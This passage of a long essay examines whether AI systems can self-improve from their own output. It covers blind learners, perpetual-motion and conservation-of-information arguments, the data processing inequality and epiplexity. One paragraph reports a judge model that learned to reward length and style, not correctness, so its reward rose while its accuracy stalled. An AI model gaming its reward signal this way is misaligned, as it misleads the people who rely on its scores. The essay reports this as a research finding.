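All these scores measure how closely a model resembles people, not how much it knows about the world. A model could have every fact about lavender right and still misjudge how strongly the average person associates the word with smell. None of these tests includes predicting what happens when someone pulls the bottom box out of a stack, so a low score is weak evidence of poor physical reasoning.

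### What blind people know about appearance

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could teach people born blind about colour. A blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might think "yellow" meant the flower's texture.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 adults blind from birth, and sighted adults for comparison, to sort 30 animals into groups by appearance. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for skin texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants found colour the easiest property to put into words, so its low correlation is surprising if blind people learn by remembering what sighted people tell them. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer appearance from the kind of animal. For example, someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer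 that it has feathers and wings, but not that its breast is red.

Ordinary talk may also be a poor guide to colour, since people tend to mention a colour when it is unusual. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) replied to Kim and colleagues that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. Smaller language models make a related mistake, sometimes giving the colour of a banana as green (Liu and colleagues, discussed in Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*).

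Hauptman and colleagues tested inference more directly by asking 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. The average correlation between a participant's answers and those of a sighted reference group was 0.59 for blind participants and 0.72 for sighted ones. Blind participants reasoned from what the objects are for. One explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

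GPT-4's answers to the same questions correlated at about 0.5 with those of both groups. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as text-only, but Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 among the models trained on images, so it is uncertain how much of this correlation came from text. GPT-4 was better at arbitrary facts. It gives pink as an axolotl's colour, while in one earlier study only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow. A model trained on an enormous amount of text can store many such facts, whereas a person has to infer more.

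People can learn even odd associations from language. Sighted people tend to judge red heavier than yellow, and *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who have been blind from an early age do too, though less strongly. But people don't always use what they know about colour. In one study that Kim and colleagues cite, blind people who could name the colours of common objects were less likely than sighted people to consider colour when judging how similar the objects were. The models that rated words well but listed few of the same properties as people showed a similar gap.

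Blind people's abilities also suggest that intelligence does not depend on the volume of sensory data a mind receives. Vision probably supplies most of the raw data that reach a human brain, yet being born blind does not greatly reduce a person's intelligence. Helen Keller, Turing's example, was deafblind and so received even less data, but she learned language from words that her teacher spelled into her hand, and went on to write books.

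Keller's case is good evidence that a mind doesn't need a huge quantity of sensory data. We can learn little from it about a mind with no sensory data, because Keller still had touch and movement, and she could see and hear until she was nineteen months old. Every human brain also starts with what evolution built into it, which may replace a lot of experience.

### Whether mathematics rests on the senses

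A defender of sensory experience can reply that colours and animals are the wrong test, because even the most abstract ideas come from the senses. A stack in computer science works like a pile of plates, and a queue works like a line of people. Michael Faraday sprinkled iron filings on paper above a magnet, and the lines they formed became the field lines of physics. On this view, people used such analogies to make discoveries, not just to teach them. A system without the underlying experience could repeat textbooks, but it would fail on new problems that require going back to the experience behind a concept.

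Psychologists who defend grounded cognition make the related claim that experience is part of what an abstract word means. But *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* explains that they don't assume concepts can be grounded only in the body. Someone who applies this view to mathematics could accept hours of video in place of a body. The argument therefore supports the contact claim much more than the body claim.

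The argument that a system needs its own senses to do abstract work is weakest where it assumes that a learner needs the experience a concept originally came from. A student can learn that the first item into a queue is the first one out without ever having waited in line. Language models now write working software and prove new theorems, which is hard to reconcile with the argument. A more modest version survives, because the models learned from text by people who had already turned experience into concepts, and many of the models also trained on images. Their success doesn't show that a system could have invented those concepts without that inheritance.

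Controlled comparisons would provide better evidence. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* describes the basic test, which is to compare a text-only system with a grounded one on the same tasks. If their performance doesn't measurably differ, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to those tasks. For mathematics, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether they also receive video, and give both problems that call for new concepts. If the argument is right, the model with video should do better, and its lead should grow as the problems become less familiar. The nearest existing result suggests otherwise, though it is only indirect evidence about mathematics. Pezzelle and colleagues (2021), whose work Chlapanis and colleagues review, found that training on images brought models closer to human judgements of the similarity between concrete words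 but helped little with abstract ones.

People can provide evidence too. Aristotle thought that nobody could think without mental images, and *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* treats the conceptual knowledge of people born blind as an apparent counterexample. If mathematical concepts depend on vision in particular, mathematicians born blind should find it harder to form new ones than sighted colleagues with the same training. Researchers could also suppress the features that track space, touch and movement inside a model while it works on a proof. If its proofs got worse, and suppressing unrelated features did not have the same effect, that would support the argument. If only its descriptions of flowers got worse, that would count against it.

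## The comparison with perpetual motion and conservation laws

Studies of blind people and of text-trained models measure what a learner gets from one kind of data at a time. Some researchers think a general law could settle more directly whether intelligence can bootstrap itself. They compare a machine that keeps making itself more intelligent to a perpetual motion machine, which an engineer can dismiss without examining how it works. The comparison requires a quantity that, like energy, no process inside the machine can increase. Defenders of the comparison disagree about what that quantity is.

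### Lawrence's car without fuel

Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, compared the pursuit of superintelligence to that of perpetual motion in a November 2025 blog post, *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game*. He imagined a 1925 in which every major carmaker was investing heavily in a car that needs no fuel, and wondered whether the billions now going into superintelligence are the modern equivalent. A footnote limits the comparison to a "superintelligence singularity", which is close to Good's intelligence explosion. In a March 2026 talk, *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, Lawrence argued that unlimited recursive self-improvement "violates conservation of information".

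A car without fuel would have to create energy, which the conservation of energy forbids, or run on the heat of the surrounding air alone, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. According to the second law, entropy never decreases in an isolated system, which is one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings. Entropy is roughly a measure of how widely energy has spread out.

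Lawrence connects heat to intelligence through Maxwell's demon. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that sorts the fast molecules of a gas from the slow ones. This makes one side of the container hot and the other cold, so an engine could run on the difference. The demon seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics just by knowing which molecules are fast.

Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a box. *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*, by the philosopher of science John Norton (2026), goes through this version step by step. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box, finds out which half holds the molecule, and lets the molecule push the partition back like a piston. The expansion turns kT ln 2 of heat into work, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Szilard thought that the demon must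 offset this gain when it learns which half holds the molecule. Rolf Landauer's followers think the offset comes later, when the demon clears its memory for the next round, because Landauer's principle is that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat.

### What a bit costs

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A one-gigawatt data centre uses 8.64 × 10¹³ joules a day, enough to erase about 3 × 10³⁴ bits at that minimum.

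Lawrence's talk in March helps to judge the size of that number. The lowest estimate he cites for the computation in a human brain is 10¹⁵ operations per second. If each operation erases one bit, a year of this takes only about 100 joules at the Landauer limit, while a real brain uses about 600 million. On the same assumptions, the data centre could power the computation of about 350 trillion brains. Lawrence says that modern computers use billions of times the minimum energy, but dividing by one billion still leaves 350,000 brains. The estimate is generous, because an operation may erase many bits and moving data also takes energy. At 10¹⁸ operations per second, the highest figure he mentions, the number falls from 350,000 to 350.

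Landauer's principle therefore sets a minimum energy for erasing information, which anyone with enough electricity can supply. By contrast, no amount of money or ingenuity will get even one joule of free work out of a perpetual motion machine. Lawrence partly accepts this distinction. He notes that combustion engines changed the world despite thermodynamic limits, and he has no doubt that AI will too. He rules out unbounded intelligence, but Good's argument doesn't need that, because a machine could far surpass every human being and still have a limit.

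The same talk uses a limit from statistics, the Cramér–Rao bound, which fits the contact claim better. Suppose a machine has to estimate a coin's probability of landing heads from 100 tosses, and the coin is in fact fair. No unbiased method can have a standard error below five percentage points. Thinking longer about the same tosses doesn't lower that minimum, but 300 more tosses would halve it. The bound applies to quantities estimated from data, so it has no bearing on whether a machine can find a proof.

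Lawrence also calls embodiment a "thermodynamic necessity", meaning that every information processor is a physical thing with an energy supply and limited bandwidth. A server in a rack fits this description, so the argument doesn't support the claim that intelligence needs a body.

### The inaccessible game

Lawrence hopes to explain the supposed impossibility with a mathematical system that Lawrence (2025), in *The Inaccessible Game*, builds from four axioms. The game has no players. It is a set of random variables that change according to fixed rules, and nobody outside can observe them. Three of the axioms are established ones that single out entropy as the measure of information lost in a process. The fourth, which is Lawrence's own, says that the game is isolated from observation. With some further assumptions, it implies that

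h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ = C,

where C is a constant and each h is a marginal entropy, the uncertainty about one variable considered by itself.

Two fair coins illustrate what stays constant. Each has a marginal entropy of one bit, for a total of two. If the coins always land the same way up, the uncertainty about the pair, called the joint entropy H, is one bit. The other bit is the correlation between them, which Lawrence calls multi-information and writes as I. If the coins are independent, H is two bits and I is zero. In both cases I + H = 2. The rules of the game increase H as fast as the constraint allows, so correlation gradually turns into disorder. Lawrence compares this to potential energy turning into kinetic energy.

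He then argues that in systems with very many variables, under certain conditions, this conservation law corresponds to the conservation of energy, and he derives Landauer's principle from it. The paper draws no conclusion about superintelligence from this, and it's hard to see how one would follow. The conserved total measures uncertainty, not skill. For the coins, it is two bits whether or not one coin can be used to predict the other. A learner has to make its internal state match something outside it, and the game by definition rules out any exchange with the outside. Lawrence's own list of what a system must do to improve itself begins with extracting information from its environment. A system that does this is not isolated, so the conservation law doesn't apply to it.

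In the blog post, Lawrence admits that the work seems a long way from his original motivation and that he has probably made some clumsy mathematical errors. One difficulty was that the game should start with complete correlation and no joint entropy. Two coins can't start that way, because if each is uncertain then the pair is uncertain too. *The Origin of the Inaccessible Game* (Lawrence, 2026) therefore switches to von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum mechanics and allows the parts of a system to be uncertain while the whole is in a definite state.

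In *Information and Intelligence*, slides for a talk in October, Lawrence (2026) put the comparison as a question: "Same fundamental impossibility?" He also warned that if the conservation claim is flawed, everything he has built on it collapses. Yet in the blog post he had "no doubt" that the promise of superintelligence is as silly as that of perpetual motion, a degree of confidence that the mathematics so far does not support.

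### Norton's objection

Norton denies that information and thermodynamics have any deep connection. Both fields use the same formula for entropy, a sum of terms of the form −p log p, but he thinks the formula only measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, much as variance does. A gas molecule moves through all its possible states, but a memory device works only if its contents stay where they are, so the probabilities assigned to those contents express our ignorance of them.

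Norton also objects that the explanations of Szilard and Landauer do not cover every demon. Marian Smoluchowski described a lightly sprung trapdoor that only fast molecules can push open. The door neither gathers nor erases information, so those explanations do not apply to it. It fails to collect fast molecules on one side because a door light enough for a molecule to open has its own heat energy, which makes it flap and let molecules back through. Norton argues that such fluctuations defeat every demon, and that preventing them creates more entropy than Landauer's minimum. To make a single molecular step succeed with odds of 20 to 1, a device must create k ln 20 of entropy, about three times k, while Landauer's figure is about 0.69 times k.

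If a molecular-scale computer had to dissipate this much energy at each step, the data centre could power about 7 × 10³³ steps a day. Norton's view therefore implies that computing takes more energy, but it removes the main reason to think that a law about engines has any special bearing on learning. He acknowledges that a huge literature contradicts his view. Even if that literature is right, Lawrence's argument has a problem, because it gives no reason to treat an AI system as isolated.

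### Listgarten on AI-generated data

Jennifer Listgarten, who works on AI and biology at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the comparison in *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data and the distraction of ChatGPT* (2024). Scientists often have too little data to train a good model, and some hope that AI can generate the rest. She replies, without appealing to thermodynamics, that new information has to come from somewhere, and that a model can't add to the information it took from its training data and its designers' assumptions.

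She illustrates this with a story from the computer vision researcher Alyosha Efros. A few times a year, a physician with fewer than 2,000 MRI images asks him to generate more training data with a model. If the model has learned only from those images, its output can't show how the disease looks in other patients.

Listgarten rules out a "trivial cycle", in which a model's output goes straight back into the same model with the same learning objective. She accepts that an outside procedure, human or machine, can filter the output, and that a second model can help if it learned from different data or has a different inductive bias. Researchers can also add randomly rotated copies of the protein structures in a training set. This requires no new measurements, but it teaches the model that a protein's structure is the same whichever way it faces. Engineers could build that fact into the network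 instead. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, trained partly on its own predictions. Listgarten doesn't count this as a trivial cycle because the predictions were for real protein sequences.

So her rule is a form of the outside-signal claim, and a proof checker would satisfy it. The rule also allows simulation. One of the datasets she lists contains 38 million approximate quantum-mechanical calculations on 8,800 porous materials. In a sense the results were implicit in the equations, but nobody could use them until a computer had worked them out. Her rule therefore leaves room for computation to produce a great deal of useful new data.

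Listgarten is more pessimistic about experimental science and argues that AlphaFold2's success is a poor guide to it. Protein structure prediction was easy to state as a quantitative problem, and researchers could check predictions against known structures they had held back. They also had about 170,000 known structures, from an archive that would cost an estimated $20 billion to replace. By contrast, they had only 1,663 RNA structures in 2022. Listgarten thought protein structure prediction was arguably the only challenge in biology, and perhaps in all of science, where DeepMind could have succeeded so well.

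William Noble (2024), in *Response to “The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data”*, agrees that protein folding is an outlier but expects human genome data to become abundant. He argues that sequencing everyone will make economic sense as sequencing gets cheaper and more useful to doctors. He counts 30 million distinctive bases, the letters of DNA, in each person's genome. For 300 million Americans, that is 9 × 10¹⁵ bases, which he compares to Common Crawl, a 400-terabyte collection of web pages used to train language models. At two bits per base, the genomes would take up about 2,250 terabytes, though much of this would be repetitive because people share many variants. To protect privacy, he suggests training models across several biobanks without merging their data.

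In his reply, Noble addresses how fast measurements will arrive but not the argument about cycles. Using a sequencing machine is a form of contact with the physical world. If he is right, the need for such contact will slow genetics less than Listgarten feared, but that wouldn't help a field in which each data point takes a year of laboratory work.

Later evidence supports Listgarten's emphasis on data but suggests that protein folding was less exceptional than she thought. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds the clearest breakthroughs in fields with good data infrastructure, including physics, chemistry and materials science as well as structural biology. Gaps in the data still matter within protein science. According to RPI (2026), a study by its researcher Makhatadze found that structure predictors did badly on proteins containing amino acids that can gain or lose a proton,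 because their training had not prepared them for these. Makhatadze recommends checking the predictions with simulations of molecular motion, one of the sources of information that Listgarten allows.

### Dembski and Montañez on search

The mathematician William Dembski applies the comparison to search, meaning any attempt to find a rare good answer among many bad ones. He holds that a search can only redistribute existing information. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he summarises his 2025 monograph and describes its law as "in the spirit of the second law" of thermodynamics, because both are limits on what can happen.

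Dembski developed the idea as part of intelligent design, the view that life's complexity requires an intelligent cause, which biologists overwhelmingly reject. In the subtitle of *The Universe Doesn't Do Charity* (2026), Dembski promises to destroy the credibility of "Darwinian naturalism". Replying to a critic, Dembski argued that natural selection "merely siphons from existing sources of information" and so can't explain where the information came from. The theorems may be correct even if they don't support this argument against natural selection.

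The computer scientist George Montañez has extended the argument to language models. In the abstract of his Cambridge talk *Large Language Models, Model Collapse, and the Conservation of Information* (2026), he asks whether they are "perpetual information machines" that turn finite training data into endless correct text. He argues that they are not. The model collapse in the title is the deterioration of models trained on other models' output, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

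Suppose a prize is in one of 1,024 boxes and a searcher may open only one. A blind guess succeeds with probability 1/1,024. A method that raises the probability to 1/2 makes success 512 times as likely. Dembski calls the base-2 logarithm of this factor active information. Since 512 is 2⁹, the method supplies 9 bits.

A hint that correctly narrows 1,024 boxes to two would raise a searcher's chance of opening the box that holds the prize from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2, a 512-fold improvement. But a pair picked at random has only a 1 in 512 chance of including the prize. This exactly cancels the improvement, so the searcher's overall chance is still 1 in 1,024.

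Montañez's *The Famine of Forte* (2016) proves a general version of the argument, which is its strongest form. For a given problem, at most a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of all possible search strategies gain b bits or more. Someone with no knowledge to guide them needs at least b bits to find a problem on which a given algorithm gains b bits.

The theorem doesn't restrict where the 9 bits come from. A person who knows the answer could supply them by answering nine yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the number of boxes. They could also come from experience, if earlier prizes were usually in the same few boxes. As Yudkowsky argued in reply to the no-free-lunch theorem, the real world is orderly, so a searcher seldom faces a problem drawn at random from all possible problems.

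Computation can supply them too. Suppose a note on the wall gives the square of the prize box's number as 499,849. The note determines the answer completely, but it doesn't help a searcher until they work out the square root, 707. The calculation then raises their chance of finding the prize from 1/1024 to certainty, with no new information from outside. Turing made the same point about working out consequences.

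A searcher who can check boxes with little effort may not need a hint, because opening 512 of them at random gives an even chance of finding the prize. This is why a verifier is so useful to a computer, which can test an enormous number of candidates.

Critics have focused on evolution. A post on the Peaceful Science forum, *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, rejects the claim that evolutionary algorithms only return what programmers put into them. It cites an opponent who insisted this was true of one such program but then failed to find the solution the program had found. Another post, *Evaluating the 2026 Bio-Complexity papers*, says that physics already has a different principle called conservation of information, and that nobody outside intelligent design pays attention to Dembski's. That last claim is slightly overstated, since *The Famine of Forte* also applies its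 theorem to automated machine learning.

Dembski could reply to the first critic that the programmers supplied a rule for scoring solutions, and that the solution was implicit in the rule. But box 707 was implicit in the note in the same way. If working out such consequences counts as redistributing information, then so does much of what people normally call discovery.

### What would have to be isolated

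The second law lets order increase in one place if enough disorder appears elsewhere. A refrigerator cools its contents by taking in electricity and releasing heat, and a data centre also takes in electricity and releases heat. Dembski himself says that the second law neither forbids nor requires the kind of order that interests him. For example, a compact disc of Beethoven and one of radio noise are thermally equivalent.

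A defender of the comparison can get an impossibility result only by also assuming that the AI system is isolated from information. That assumption is false of a system that reads new web pages, talks to users or receives laboratory results. It might be true of a sealed data centre, but AlphaZero could have trained in one and still have become stronger than Stockfish, since it needed no information beyond the rules of chess.

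A defender of conservation of information can reply that AlphaZero's skill was implicit in the rules from the start. In that case, the supposed law is compatible with a machine sealed off from the world reaching superhuman skill, and the same might happen in mathematics or programming. If the skill was not implicit in the rules, AlphaZero created it by computation and the law is false.

The comparison works much better for facts that can't be worked out from what the machine already contains. Suppose the stored data and known laws fit equally well whether a new drug damages the liver or is harmless. A sealed data centre could run for a century without determining which is true, because that requires a new observation, which more electricity can't replace. The data processing inequality, a theorem about what can be learned from data without going back to their source, makes this limit precise.

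## What information theory forbids and what it allows

The data processing inequality is a theorem in information theory, the field Claude Shannon founded in 1948. It applies whenever someone can learn about one thing only through another. Suppose a historian's only evidence about a battle is one soldier's letter. The historian can translate the letter, summarise it or compare its sentences, but none of this will add to the information it contains about the battle. Sceptics often cite the theorem as a reason why a model cannot improve by training on its own output.

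### The theorem and its proof

The entropy of a quantity X, written H(X), measures uncertainty about X in bits, as in Lawrence's game. It is the average of log₂ 1/p, where p is the probability of the value X takes. This gives one bit for a fair coin and zero for a coin with two heads.

The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which finding out Y reduces the uncertainty about X:

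I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. The mutual information is zero if X and Y are independent, and it equals H(X) if Y determines X.

Now suppose that some process makes Z out of Y, perhaps with the help of random numbers that have no connection with X. The process can be as clever as one likes, but it has no other access to X. The theorem is that

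I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) proves that Z can't carry more information about X than Y does. The proof counts in two ways what Y and Z together reveal about X. Someone who sees Y first learns I(X; Y), and Z then adds nothing, because it contains only what the process took from Y and some irrelevant noise. Someone who sees Z first learns I(X; Z), plus whatever Y then adds. Both end up with the same total, so I(X; Z) equals I(X; Y) minus what Y adds for someone who already has Z. That amount can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; Y).

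### A model that trains on its own answers

In a closed loop, all of the next model's information about the world comes from the current model, so by the theorem the next model can't contain more than the current one does.

Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and hides it. A model has some evidence about the result, and its guess is right 90% of the time, whichever way the coin landed. Knowing the guess leaves an uncertainty of 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1), or about 0.469 of the original 1 bit, so the guess carries 0.531 bits about the coin.

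The model now writes a million more answers. Whether they repeat its guess every time or nine times in ten, they reflect the same estimate, so someone who reads them all still has at most 0.531 bits. A million independent guesses, each with a 90% chance of being right, would settle the question. But the model's answers all depend on the same evidence, so if that evidence is misleading, it affects all of them.

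Then someone looks at the coin and tells the model whether its guess was right. If it was, the coin shows the side the model guessed, and if not, it shows the other. The verdict has supplied the missing 0.469 bits, so the model now has the full bit. But a person who hears only the verdict learns nothing about the coin, because the guess is as likely to be right for heads as for tails.

Under the theorem, a closed loop can keep the information it has, but copying is usually imperfect. If the next model copies the current model's guess correctly only 90% of the time, its own guess is right 82% of the time and carries 0.320 bits. Another such round leaves 0.198 bits. *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a related result for models that learn to reproduce a distribution from finite samples. If the share of outside signal shrinks towards zero, their output loses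 variety and drifts at random.

### How complex a program's output can be

A similar limit holds without any mention of probability. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million digits of π have a low complexity, because a short program can calculate them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

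K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a fixed constant. To prove this, one joins the shortest program for x to the shortest program for f, which gives a program that prints f(x).

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney (2008) used this limit to argue against recursive self-improvement (RSI) in a mailing-list post, *Is there a model for RSI?*, pointing out that no machine can output another of greater algorithmic complexity. He asked for an example, even a simple simulated world, in which agents became more intelligent without an outside test of intelligence, and knew of none. He also listed arguments for RSI, including that evolution, by his estimate, used only 10⁷ bits of genetic information to produce brains that can learn 10⁹ bits.

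Mahoney later proved a sharper bound, reported in Yampolskiy's 2015 survey of possible obstacles, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. In a sequence of programs that each write the next, the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n. Anyone who has the first program can obtain the nth by running the sequence and stopping at the right point, so the only extra information they need is n. A million generations therefore add only about 20 bits. Yampolskiy inferred that self-improving software could gain very little knowledge in practice.

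He also offered a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, rewrites itself and then can. The original program did the rewriting, so the rewriting was part of how it solved the problem, and it could solve the problem all along.

This proof works only if we credit a program with everything its descendants will ever do. In *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky compared such reasoning to the claim that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist". A comment on a forum post, *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self*, gives AlphaZero as an example. AlphaZero has almost the same Kolmogorov complexity after one game of self-play as after 10²⁰ games, because changing the number of games takes only a few characters of code, but only the version with 10²⁰ games can already play well.

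Yudkowsky accepted that a closed system without a source of true randomness can't increase its Kolmogorov complexity, but he denied that this limits its abilities. He imagined a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. The winner may have intricate biology, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than the program's. Adding random bits to a program would raise its complexity without making it any more capable.

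A better program can even be simpler than a worse one. Another comment on the forum post describes two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them. The other needs only the starting position, the velocity, the Moon's gravity and the formula for a parabola.

Complexity does impose one real limit. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem in general, and a given program can solve it at most for programs not much more complex than itself. Yudkowsky conceded that a sealed mind could not get past such limits, but he thought they were extraordinarily remote, because with enough time and memory a few hundred bits of code might produce a simulated universe containing a civilisation of mathematicians. He also doubted that sensors would help, because looking at the stars tells observers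 where in the universe they are but seldom gives them a theorem they could not have found without looking. So in mathematics, this limit gives little support to the contact claim.

### Open and closed pipelines

Li and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, use the data processing inequality to explain why self-generated data sometimes improve a model and sometimes ruin it. They call a training pipeline information-open if an outside signal S carries information about the target X that the data D don't already contain:

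I(X; S | D) > 0

The signal could be a proof checker's verdict, an environment's response or a fixed judge's score. Without such a signal, the pipeline is information-closed. The model's information about the target cannot exceed I(X; D) + I(X; S | D). In the coin example, the guess contributes 0.531 bits to this total and the verdict contributes 0.469. Random sampling adds nothing to the total, but it produces a variety of answers that can be selected from using the signal.

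The criterion predicts that a closed pipeline will stagnate or decay, while an open one can keep improving as long as the signal adds information. It also predicts that a signal will stop working if it changes along with the model. Li and colleagues trained a judge model to infer users' wishes from their conversations and decide whether responses complied, then repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts. It accepted fewer responses each time and ended up rejecting nearly all of them, although the responses had not changed. This fits the prediction only loosely, because the theorem implies just that the judge could not gain information from the retraining. A judge that became too lenient would have fitted equally well.

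Outside signals also differ in efficiency. Suppose 1,024 different proofs of a theorem are equally acceptable. A checker that accepts any of them provides up to one bit per attempt, solely about whether the attempt succeeded. A teacher who makes the model reproduce one particular proof also makes it learn which of the 1,024 the teacher happened to choose, which takes another log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Li and colleagues therefore expect right-or-wrong signals to teach skills that transfer better. They cite a judge that learned only from the correctness of mathematical answers, yet did better on code, logic and general reasoning than judges trained with rewards specific to those fields.

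The comparison somewhat understates the teacher's value. A model that finds an acceptable proof once in a million attempts learns almost nothing from a typical verdict, whereas a written proof shows it what to do. Turing wanted a richer channel than rewards and punishments for a similar reason.

A noisy signal can still work. When Li and colleagues had a judge score 1,000 responses sixteen times each, all sixteen verdicts matched for only 24% of the responses, but training with this judge still succeeded. Random disagreements tend to cancel out over many examples, but consistent errors do not. In another experiment, all the correct solutions came from Google's Gemini models, which write at length, and all the incorrect ones from MiMo models, which are terse. A judge meant to learn correctness instead learned to recognise length and style. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced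 test stopped improving, until the researchers mixed the sources. They expect learners to pick up whichever pattern is easiest to exploit, but acknowledge that this does not follow from the theorem.

The criterion works less well for its best examples. A proof checker is a fixed program. If the training data include its source code, the model already has everything that determines the checker's verdicts on its attempts, so I(X; S | D) is zero and the pipeline counts as closed. Even if the model has never seen the code, a checker whose program is 100,000 bits long can't supply more than 100,000 bits in total, however many verdicts it returns. Yet training against proof checkers is among the successes that the paper tries to explain. Anything a model gains beyond the checker's code can't be information in Shannon's sense, so something else must account for it.

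### When the answer is already there

Shannon's theory doesn't measure how much computation it takes to draw conclusions from information. The number 10,403 completely determines its prime factors, 101 and 103, just as the note on the wall determined which box held the prize, but someone who knows the number still has to look for the factors. If they divide by each prime in turn, they will find one on the 26th attempt. For the product of two 300-digit primes, the same method could take around 10²⁹⁷ divisions. Even the best published methods would take far too long to be useful at this size.

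Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to the prediction methods an observer can use. The usable information that X gives about Y is how much the observer's best predictions of Y improve, in bits, when the observer also sees X. If the observer can use any method, this equals mutual information. For a realistic observer, an encrypted message carries almost no usable information about an enemy's plans, while the decrypted text may carry a great deal. Decryption can therefore increase usable information, so the data processing inequality, which holds for mutual information, does not apply to it.

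### Computation stored in data

The essayist Gwern Branwen used the same gap to defend training on the output of earlier models. According to *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, the inequality "means much less than meets the eye", because what people get out of a dataset also depends on how much computation they apply to it.

One of Branwen's examples is a language model that trains on transcripts of games played by Stockfish. The rules of chess already determine which moves are good, so the transcripts contain no information that the rules lack. But Stockfish examined many possible continuations before each move, and the transcripts record what it found. Training stores the results of this large computation in the language model, which can then produce similar moves immediately, without a search, and play fairly good fast chess.

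A model can also do this with its own output. If it writes 100 answers to each question and trains on the best, it learns to give first answers about as good as the best of 100 used to be. It can then spend the same computation on harder questions. By contrast, a person who picks one of 1,024 samples does add information, but at most 10 bits.

How far this can go depends on how the system picks the best answer. Branwen thinks a program like AlphaZero, which can check its moves against the game itself, can correct its own systematic errors and become arbitrarily good. The essay doesn't extend this to language models, which had no comparable way to improve without limit.

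A model that trains on the answers it judges to be its best improves only if it is better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of self-training sharpening. They accept that it can't create information the model lacks, and describe the gain as computational. A model can easily calculate the probability it assigns to a given response, but finding the most probable response can be extremely hard. Sharpening makes the model's most probable responses easier to produce. On this account, the gain should stop once the model reliably gives the answers it already rates highest, unless its ratings improve too.

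### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They start from the idea that a good explanation of a dataset makes it possible to compress it. To send someone the data X, one can send a program P that assigns a probability to every possible dataset, and then the details that the program could not predict. The total length in bits is

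|P| + log₂ 1/P(X),

where |P| is the length of the program and P(X) is the probability it gives to the actual data. Among all the programs that can run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that makes this total smallest on average. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, a name short for "epistemic complexity". The average of the other term, log₂ 1/P*(X), is the time-bounded entropy, which covers whatever looks like noise to a learner with that much time.

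A million coin tosses have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program gives heads and tails equal probability every time. A million alternating zeros and ones have little of either. English text has a lot of both, since a good model of it has to be large and still can't predict every word.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from how they learn. One rough method adds up, over the course of training, how far a network's prediction loss is above its final value. If the loss averages five bits per token over a million tokens and ends at four, the network has absorbed about a million bits of structure. A slower and more rigorous method measures how much information one network needs in order to learn from another.

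The paper presents three statements that classical information theory supports but machine learning seems to contradict. One is that a deterministic process can't add information. AlphaZero seems to contradict this because it began with only the short rules of chess and a simple learning procedure, and ended with megabytes of learned skill.

Information theory also implies that the order of the data makes no difference, because X followed by Y contains as much information as Y followed by X. But a learner with limited time can find one order harder to predict than the other. For example, multiplying two primes is much easier than recovering them from their product. Finzi and colleagues tested the effect of order with recorded chess games. A model that saw the final position first and then predicted the moves learned more structure than one that saw the moves first. After further training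 on new tasks, it matched the other model on chess puzzles and was better at judging which side was ahead.

A model that learns to predict data may be able to do more than reproduce the process that generated them, contrary to the remaining statement. For example, a detective novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to solve the crime. Prediction can therefore require reasoning that the novelist never had to do. If so, training on human writing does not necessarily limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it.

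### What a deterministic program can add

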